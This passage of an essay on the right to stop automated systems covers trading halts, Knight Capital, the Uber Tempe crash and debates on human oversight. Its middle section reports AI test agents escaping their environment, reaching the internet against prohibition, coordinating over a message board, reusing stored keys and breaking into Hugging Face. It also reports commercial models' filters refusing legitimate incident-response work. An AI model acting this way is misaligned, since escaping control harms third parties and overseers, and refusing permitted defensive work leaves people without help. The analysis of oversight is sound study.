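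The Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan does the same for individual shares. Nobody may trade a share outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a share averaging $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes, and the pause can last another five.

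Circuit breakers let a computer stop trading first, which gives people time to find out what happened. This order makes sense when diagnosis takes minutes and the damage grows every second. However, investors who urgently need to sell have to wait.

A circuit breaker reacts to prices, so it can miss a faulty program that buys millions of shares without moving the price much. It can also miss a gradual change. If a share rises by 10 per cent over 45 minutes, the band of permitted prices rises with it, and the share price may never reach the edge of the band.

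### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router, the software that sends customers' orders to the market. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings.

1. In the days before, a technician installed new software on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
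2. From 8.01 a.m., a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
3. The market opened at 9.30. Some customers' orders activated the old function on the eighth server, which kept sending new orders to the market after the originals had been filled.
4. Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account. Several systems fed that account, so they couldn't quickly tell where the shares were coming from.
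5. Technicians looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too.
6. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

By then, 212 customer orders had led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

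Knight's staff spent the 45 minutes trying to diagnose the fault so that they could repair the router, although they had enough time to disconnect it from the market and could have done so without knowing what was wrong. The SEC concluded that technicians had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect it. The staff may also have had a reason to hesitate, because the router handled at least 1 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares, and disconnecting it would have disrupted service to customers.

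If the unwanted positions grew steadily, they grew by about $2.5 million a second. Disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $740 million, a ninth of the final total. An alert after five seconds, the longest delay the EU now allows, would have come when the positions had reached about $12 million.

An automatic limit would have worked even better. The account had a $2 million limit, which its positions would have exceeded within a second at that rate. But Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. Its main monitoring tool relied on people watching it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. Such delays are a good reason for the EU's annual stress tests, in which firms must run their systems at twice the highest volume of the previous six months.

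Rule 15c3-5 was already in force, and Knight broke it. The company had checked that its existing controls worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. It had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group. A requirement for automatic stops therefore protects people only if someone checks that the stops cover every route to the market.

### The attack on Hugging Face

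In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test measured hacking skills, so OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

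| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff link it to a hacking test and advise that they don't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff discover that agents have taken control of an internal service, and take it offline |
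| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13–16 July | Hugging Face detects and contains the intrusion, then announces it without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI stops the tests and traces the intrusion to its agents |
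| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI completes the shutdown of the main model's family |

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time but did not know that they were attacking another company. It found out a week after the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no control over the agents, so it could only force them out of its own systems.

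Hugging Face stopped the intruders without first finding out who they were. It closed the route they had used, revoked the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's staff and AI agents with detecting and stopping the activity. Knight's staff had tried to find the source of the trades before stopping them, which takes much longer when the source is hard to find.

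AI agents also helped Hugging Face with the diagnosis, working through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. It had to switch to an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should find out beforehand whether the AI will carry out the work.

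### Why OpenAI did not stop the test earlier

The first clear chance to stop the tests came on 27 June, more than three weeks before OpenAI ended them. Continuing looks bad in hindsight, but agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack, so suspicious activity was weaker evidence of a problem than it would have been elsewhere. The on-call staff had permission and plenty of time to look into the alert, but they seem to have misjudged what it meant. According to OpenAI, even after the discovery on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand why the messages between agents mattered.

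On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. OpenAI has since changed what happens when staff are unsure. Its monitoring system is now meant to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If they can't confirm that it is a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end tests automatically if no one responds, much as a Level 3 car stops when its driver doesn't take over.

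An hour's delay is still too long to prevent some kinds of harm. On 11 July, agents obtained confidential data from Hugging Face, including credentials, three minutes after they began that step of the attack. They shared the credentials with other agents 26 minutes later. If an alert had been sent at the start of that step and the agents had been stopped an hour later, it would have been too late to keep the credentials secret, but still more than ten hours before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers.

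OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but the company made this assessment already knowing what to look for. Alerts are also useful only if staff act on them, and staff did have an alert on 27 June.

Stopping a single agent would have achieved little. Forlini reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and 700 that took part in the attack. The agents joined gradually and shared what they had learned, so the rest could have continued without any one of them.

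### Withdrawing two Anthropic models

A month earlier, Anthropic had stopped two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, far more quickly. The US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals from using them, reportedly with 90 minutes' notice, and Anthropic withdrew them from everyone.

The order named the models, and one company controlled access to them, so nobody had to search for the source of a problem. But the stop was much broader than the order required. Mythos 5 was available only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, who lost a tool they were using for protection. A method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards had prompted the order. Anthropic trained a filter to block that method, then restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July.

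It is unclear whether the emergency justified such a short deadline. Perez notes that the government did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic argued that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that it had not been shown to cause harm. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process based on technical facts. A government could act quickly and still allow for review by ordering a short pause first and requiring evidence to extend it, though even a short pause would disrupt people who depend on the model.

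### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

These episodes are unusual partly because somebody stopped the system. Perez collected about 1,400 incidents of AI harm and had two language models from different companies classify them independently, under rules he fixed in advance. He kept 1,213 for the analysis and found no stop in about 80 per cent of them.

The models also classified what was missing in cases where a stop had been possible but did not happen. For informational, economic and societal harms, such as false news stories, it was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical capacity to stop. A new legal right would therefore do little in most of the agent cases unless someone also built the technical means to stop the agents.

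The 80 per cent figure doesn't measure how often stops succeed overall, because a stop that works before any harm occurs may never appear in a collection of harmful incidents. Incident reports may also omit stops that did happen. Using two language models reduces the effect of one model's mistakes, but both could misread a vague report in the same way. Judging whether a stop would have been possible is even harder, because it means assessing something that didn't happen. The broad contrast between missing authority and missing technology is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

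### Four places to stop an agent

Besides a model, an agent needs accounts, tools and computers, which may belong to different companies. The attack on Hugging Face shows what stopping an agent at each of these points can do and what it can miss.

| Where | What the stop does | In July 2026 | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Ends the running of the model | OpenAI shut down the main model's family | Forgotten copies, such as one OpenAI found and shut down six days after the others |
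| Account | Revokes passwords and keys | Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials | Agents with other credentials |
| Tool | Cuts the agent off from a service | OpenAI took a compromised service offline | Other routes, since agents reached the internet again within three days |
| Infrastructure | Shuts down computers or network connections | OpenAI blocked outgoing connections from its test systems | Programs already running on another company's computers |

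Revoking one account affects few other people but may leave the agent running. Cutting off a network is more thorough but interrupts everyone else on it. OpenAI acknowledged that its new restrictions would slow its research. An overseer who has a choice should probably begin with a broad stop when the harm is severe and its source unclear, then restore the harmless parts. Trying the narrow stop first makes more sense when the hazard is smaller.

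Stopping AI agents also requires dealing with what they leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found keys that earlier agents had stored and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. If OpenAI had only ended the earlier agents' tasks, the later agents could still have used those keys.

Perez proposes a legal duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent wherever this is possible, and emergency powers to order a stop at the infrastructure level. This would go further than the stop button in Article 14 of the AI Act or than H.R. 9917, which focuses on what the developer can switch off. It would also create a coordination problem, because a cloud company can switch off a rented computer within seconds but may not know whether that computer is running a rogue agent or a hospital's booking system.

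A partial solution could be to adapt the EU's trading rules, which require firms to know which algorithm is behind each order. If every action by an agent carried a label identifying the agent and its operator, a cloud company could find and stop the right program without shutting down others. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of agent, task or workload, which would allow similarly targeted stops within one company. Labels would work less well against agents that hide their identity, so the broader stops would still be necessary.

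### Delaying irreversible actions

None of these measures reverses what an algorithm or agent has already done. Cancelling Knight's remaining orders could not undo the 4 million trades it had already made. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials, but it could not retrieve the four private code repositories that the agents had downloaded.

A system can instead hold an irreversible action for a set time so that someone can cancel it. The hold has to be longer than the time people need to notice and respond. If an agent tries to delete a customer database and staff may take an hour to react to an alert, a ten-minute hold gives little protection. A 24-hour hold is long enough on a weekday, but the agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend, and a hold that starts on Friday evening expires on Saturday evening, when the office may be empty.

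A delay is useful only if someone has the power to cancel during it. At the time of Knight's trades, the Code of Federal Regulations allowed up to three business days between a share trade and the exchange of shares for money. Knight couldn't use that time to cancel its trades, because they were already binding. Exchanges can cancel some clearly erroneous trades, but other traders need to rely on most trades being final.

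Delaying actions so that people can check them also creates work. Suppose a company runs 200 agents, each of which takes 500 actions a day, and holds the 1 per cent of actions that are irreversible. Reviewers then have 1,000 actions to check each day. At two minutes each, this takes 33 hours, or a full day's work for about four people. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, the reviewers will approve almost everything and may start to do so without looking. The company could reduce the work by holding only large payments and deletions, but it would then miss the harm that many small actions can do together.

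The effect of a hold also depends on what happens when it expires. If a reviewer can only veto an action, a harmful one goes ahead when they aren't paying attention, but if the action needs their approval, their inattention blocks useful work. Requiring approval is the better default for erasing a company's only copy of its records, while a veto may be enough for deleting old drafts.

Some actions are too urgent to delay. An agent that discovers a stolen password should revoke it immediately, even if this locks out an employee, because an attacker could use the password in the meantime. The system therefore needs a list of urgent actions that are exempt from the delay. A faulty agent could misuse any exemption, but limiting how many accounts an agent may lock in an hour would reduce that risk without slowing the first response.

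The hardest cases are actions that don't look irreversible. A rule that requires a check only before deletions and payments would let an agent read a password immediately, because reading a file doesn't change it. But nobody can make the agent's operator, or anyone the agent has told, forget the password. For confidential data, the check has to come before the agent gets access.

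## Deciding what a stop right is worth when it comes too late

Some harms happen too fast for anyone to check or cancel the action first. Critics think a right to stop the system can do harm when people can rarely use it in time, because it makes the person who holds it easy to blame and makes the system look safer than it is.

### Blaming the nearest person

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, its operator can take the blame for something they could barely control, which protects the technology's reputation. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside.

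One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they switched off pumps that had started automatically. No gauge showed them the water level directly, and the reading they relied on was misleading. Managers had also known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that workers were clearing when the accident began. Newspapers nevertheless blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not those of the managers or designers.

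Elish's other main case is Air France flight 447. US news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus knew that the speed sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. She also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so a pilot who needs longer is formally the only part of the system that failed.

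Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press and the courts focused on the manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned, and partly because the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation.

Elish chose these few famous accidents to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of flight 447 also made real mistakes. And Elish writes about public blame, which may differ from what a court decides.

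### Approving a system because someone watches it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to wrong outputs and override correct ones. Second, the policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility.

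One of his examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, partly because they were free to disregard it. Another is a man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software matched him to a thief. Officers were supposed to check the match, so the police could blame the arrest on poor detective work instead of the software.

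Judges and detectives already have hours or days, so giving people more time would not answer Green's objection. Even slow decisions can become rushed if there are enough of them. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he says the people who review decisions to ban Gmail accounts have many cases and a tight schedule.

But Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people do sometimes catch a computer's errors. They cite a study by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) of a US child-protection hotline where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, which may explain why they did better than someone who sees only the score.

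Green wants to keep people involved in these decisions. He also wants an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the plan.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 70 km/h with one operator behind the wheel. The timeline comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

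| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 s | The operator looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 s | The car detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | The car switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 s | The car recognises an emergency, but holds back its brakes for one second and gives no alert |
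| About 1 s | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 s | The car sounds an alert and prepares to slow down gently |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 63 km/h |

Nobody could have used an alert that came 0.2 seconds before impact.

However, the operator's job was to watch the road, not to wait for an alert. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend before the crash site. That limit seems slightly too strict, because the NTSB subtracted roughly the whole braking time of 2.1 seconds. Subtracting half, as for the driver facing the lorry, gives about 2.8 seconds. That is probably enough for someone watching the road with a foot over the brake, as Uber required, although some attentive drivers on the Volvo track hit the obstacle after waiting for the car to brake.

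Uber had made the operator's attention more important by removing other protection:

- It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 16 km/h in the other three.
- Its software did not expect people to cross away from a crosswalk, although its training taught operators to expect them.
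- It had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.
- It had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings. On this trip, the operator spent about a third of the time the car was moving looking down.

The software could have done far more even at the last moment. When it recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg and needed about 21 metres to stop under full braking. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly. Uber had limited automatic braking to less than the car could manage, and had programmed the car not to brake hard if doing so could not prevent a crash.

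In March 2019 a county prosecutor announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, but in 2020 a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

The operator was partly to blame. She had permission to stop the car, working brakes and probably enough time, but she was streaming television on her phone against company rules. However, the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation, because people monitor a system less well when it rarely fails. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber could predict that some operators would stop watching, and had already caught 18 of them using phones. The person convicted of a crime had the least influence over the car's design, as one would expect from Elish's argument.

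### How a jury divided the fault in *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil court can divide responsibility in a way that a criminal court cannot. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot engaged ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked car. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the parked car, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

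In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67 per cent of the fault to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. Tesla asked the trial judge to throw out the verdict and said it would appeal.

The driver had the right to brake and clearly failed to use it, but the jury still found Tesla partly at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The verdict is evidence against the idea that the nearest person always takes the blame. However, it is only one jury's decision and doesn't bind other courts, and the jury assigned the driver twice as much of the fault as Tesla.

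### Why the right may still be worth keeping

A right to stop an AI system can work well against slow harm even if it is useless against a crash. If a hospital's software gives slightly wrong doses for months, a doctor who stops it in the third month still protects every later patient. OpenAI's staff had weeks to stop the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

A duty to provide a stop also makes companies build one. Perez recounts that in 1893 the US Congress required railways to fit continuous brakes so that the engineer could control a train's speed. Before that, brakemen often had to apply hand brakes car by car. A legal right to stop the train would have achieved little if the engineer had no practical way to do it. A similar duty may be needed for AI agents, since the main thing missing in Perez's incidents was the technical means to stop them.

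Somebody also needs the authority to stop a use of AI that has turned out badly. Perez notes that a US executive order of June 2026 recognises the risks of advanced AI agents but does not establish who may order a company to halt one. When nobody has that authority, people who agree that a system is dangerous can still lose days arguing over whose decision it is.

People do other jobs besides stopping a system. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish nine roles. A person may correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, or take responsibility for it. A person may also slow the process down, stand in for human values, connect the system to its users, or keep a job that would otherwise disappear. A judge who rarely spots a wrong risk score can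 still explain a sentence to the defendant and give an appeal court something to review. The Uber operator had no such role. Her main job was to prevent crashes, so a stop that came too late was worth very little.

Lawmakers who require a human in the loop should therefore specify that person's purpose. If the purpose is to have someone to hold responsible, the person may serve it without preventing any harm, which is what worries Elish.

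Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their four requirements for an effective overseer (causal power, knowledge and self-control) also make her morally responsible. An overseer who can't act in time lacks the power to change the outcome, so she isn't an effective safeguard and it is unfair to blame her. They call a broken stop button a "pseudo-option" and note that a button that works for only a split second may also leave a person powerless.

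This test is harder to apply to the Tempe case. The operator could have braked, and she could have seen the danger by looking up. But Sterz and colleagues also think a job can be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, and the overseer then lacks self-control through no fault of her own. Choosing to watch television is different from letting one's mind wander, but a badly designed job makes both more likely.

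Much of the harm that critics describe comes more from how companies and courts treat a stop right than from the right itself. A company can let an operator press the stop button without counting her as a safeguard, and a court can recognise that she was allowed to press it without assuming that she had time to do so. The UK's protection from liability during the transition period works similarly.

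### Matching the right to the speed of the hazard

A compromise is to keep the right to stop everywhere but count the overseer as a safeguard only when people have enough time to act. For hazards that develop in less than a stated time, the provider would have to supply automatic protection. UN Regulation 157 already takes this approach to imminent collisions. Similarly, an insulin pump could need an automatic dose limit to prevent an overdose that takes one minute, while a nurse could deal with a fault that builds up over a day.

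It is hard to decide who should set the time and on what evidence. Even the starting point can be disputed. In Tempe, Uber could have claimed that the driver had 5.6 seconds, counting from when the car detected Herzberg. The figure was 3.9 seconds from the end of the bend, where an attentive driver would probably have seen her, and 0.2 seconds from the alert. If automatic braking were required whenever a driver had less than five seconds, Uber would have needed it under the second and third counts but not the first.

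A company that sets its own limit has a reason to choose a convenient one, and Boeing's four-second assumption was far from what pilots did. A regulator is more independent but knows less about the system and its users. The best arrangement is probably for a standards body to set the method and the pass mark, the provider to run the test, and someone independent to check it. The provider should also have to publish the result, so that a hospital can see whether the test resembled conditions on its own wards.

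*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking oversight under the AI Act. An auditor with a checklist would confirm that there is a stop button and that the overseer has been trained. This is easy to do, but Uber's car would have passed. An auditor could instead watch overseers at work and record whether they notice errors and intervene when they should. This tests oversight more directly, but it needs experts, takes time and may have to be repeated after a software update or a change of staff.

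Such tests also need more people than one might expect. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95 per cent sure that at least 95 per cent of overseers can stop a system in time. If every participant succeeds, the smallest adequate number of participants, n, satisfies:

*0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05*

To show with 95 per cent confidence that at least 95 per cent of overseers can react in time, a test needs 59 people and no failures. To show the same for 99 per cent of overseers, it needs 299 people and still no failures. Each person can be surprised only once, because people react faster the second time.

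A large carmaker can afford this more easily than a small software company. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test where a checklist gives no clear answer. The time budget could help decide which systems need a test. If an overseer has a week to act and needs an hour, there is no need to measure her reaction time, though someone may still need to test whether she notices the problem. If she has ten seconds and needs about five, only a test can show how often she will be late.

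An imperfect standard would be better than none. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify its choice afterwards as the best available.

But an official time could also be used against the overseer. If a standard sets five seconds and an overseer takes six, a court may think she was careless, even if the tests showed that one person in twenty needs that long. Elish sees this problem in the certification of autopilots. The standard should therefore state that the time is a design requirement and not a measure of individual fault.

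### The cost of mistaken stops

Uber delayed its car's braking by one second because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The fear was reasonable. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, not counting the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car. The NTSB doesn't report how many of these followed sudden braking, but needless emergency stops would surely cause more rear-end collisions.

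After the crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 40 km/h, compared with 72 km/h before, so removing the delay might still have increased false alarms at the old speed.

How certain a system should be before it stops depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, as it did for a Patriot battery deciding whether to fire. If hitting a pedestrian is 200 times as bad as a needless emergency stop, the car should brake whenever the probability of hitting one is above about 0.5 per cent. Among stops made close to that threshold, about 200 would be needless for every one that involved a real pedestrian. Each stop would be justified, but passengers and other drivers would soon lose patience and the company would face pressure to make the system less sensitive. Better sensors help more than a different threshold because they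 reduce both kinds of mistake.

Mistaken stops can also do harm when the AI system doesn't control moving machinery. If an official suspends a program that pays housing benefit because some payments look wrong, thousands of people may miss their rent. It would be better to hold only the doubtful payments, or to return to an older system that still works.

How an employer treats overseers affects which mistakes they make. An overseer who could be prosecuted for missing a hazard, but never has to answer for needless stops, will stop the system too often. Sterz and colleagues describe the opposite problem, in which overseers who must file a report for each override may accept outputs they know are wrong. The Patriot crews faced pressure from both sides, since they could have been killed if they held fire, and firing killed three airmen.

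### Where the views really part

Elish, Green, and Sterz and colleagues all accept that a person can be formally responsible but powerless in practice, and none of them thinks a stop button is enough. Their arguments lead to different policies because several questions remain open.

One open question is whether a stop right adds to other protection or replaces it. Uber disabled automatic braking and relied on its operator, which supports critics who say it replaces other protection. European machinery law accepts the emergency stop only as a backup to other safeguards, so legislators can prevent such replacement if the rule is clear. We would learn more from comparing similar products under rules that do and don't require other safeguards than from another accident report.

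People also disagree about how good oversight can become. Sterz and colleagues expect better training, displays and job design to help, while Green finds the evidence for such improvements inconsistent. The hotline study supports optimism about slow decisions made by people who have their own information. But the Volvo experiments and the many Tesla crashes in which the hazard was visible for five seconds or more support pessimism about fast and silent failures. The answer may depend on the task.

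Two cases can't settle whether courts blame the wrong person when automated systems fail. In the Tempe case, only the operator was convicted. In *Benavides*, the jury put most of the fault on the driver, and most of the $243 million it awarded against the company was punitive damages. A count of prosecutions and verdicts after such failures would show which outcome is typical.

The deepest disagreement is over what to do before there is evidence that oversight works. Green would bar a government agency from using an algorithm until the agency has shown that people can oversee it effectively. Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight but doesn't require testing it with people before the system goes on sale. Waiting protects people from systems that nobody can stop in time, but it also withholds systems that may be safer than what they replace. For a car or an insulin pump, a manufacturer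 can estimate the harm from either choice and test the overseers before anyone depends on them. For an AI agent whose failures nobody has seen yet, there may be no realistic test, and the choice depends on how much unmeasured risk people are willing to accept.
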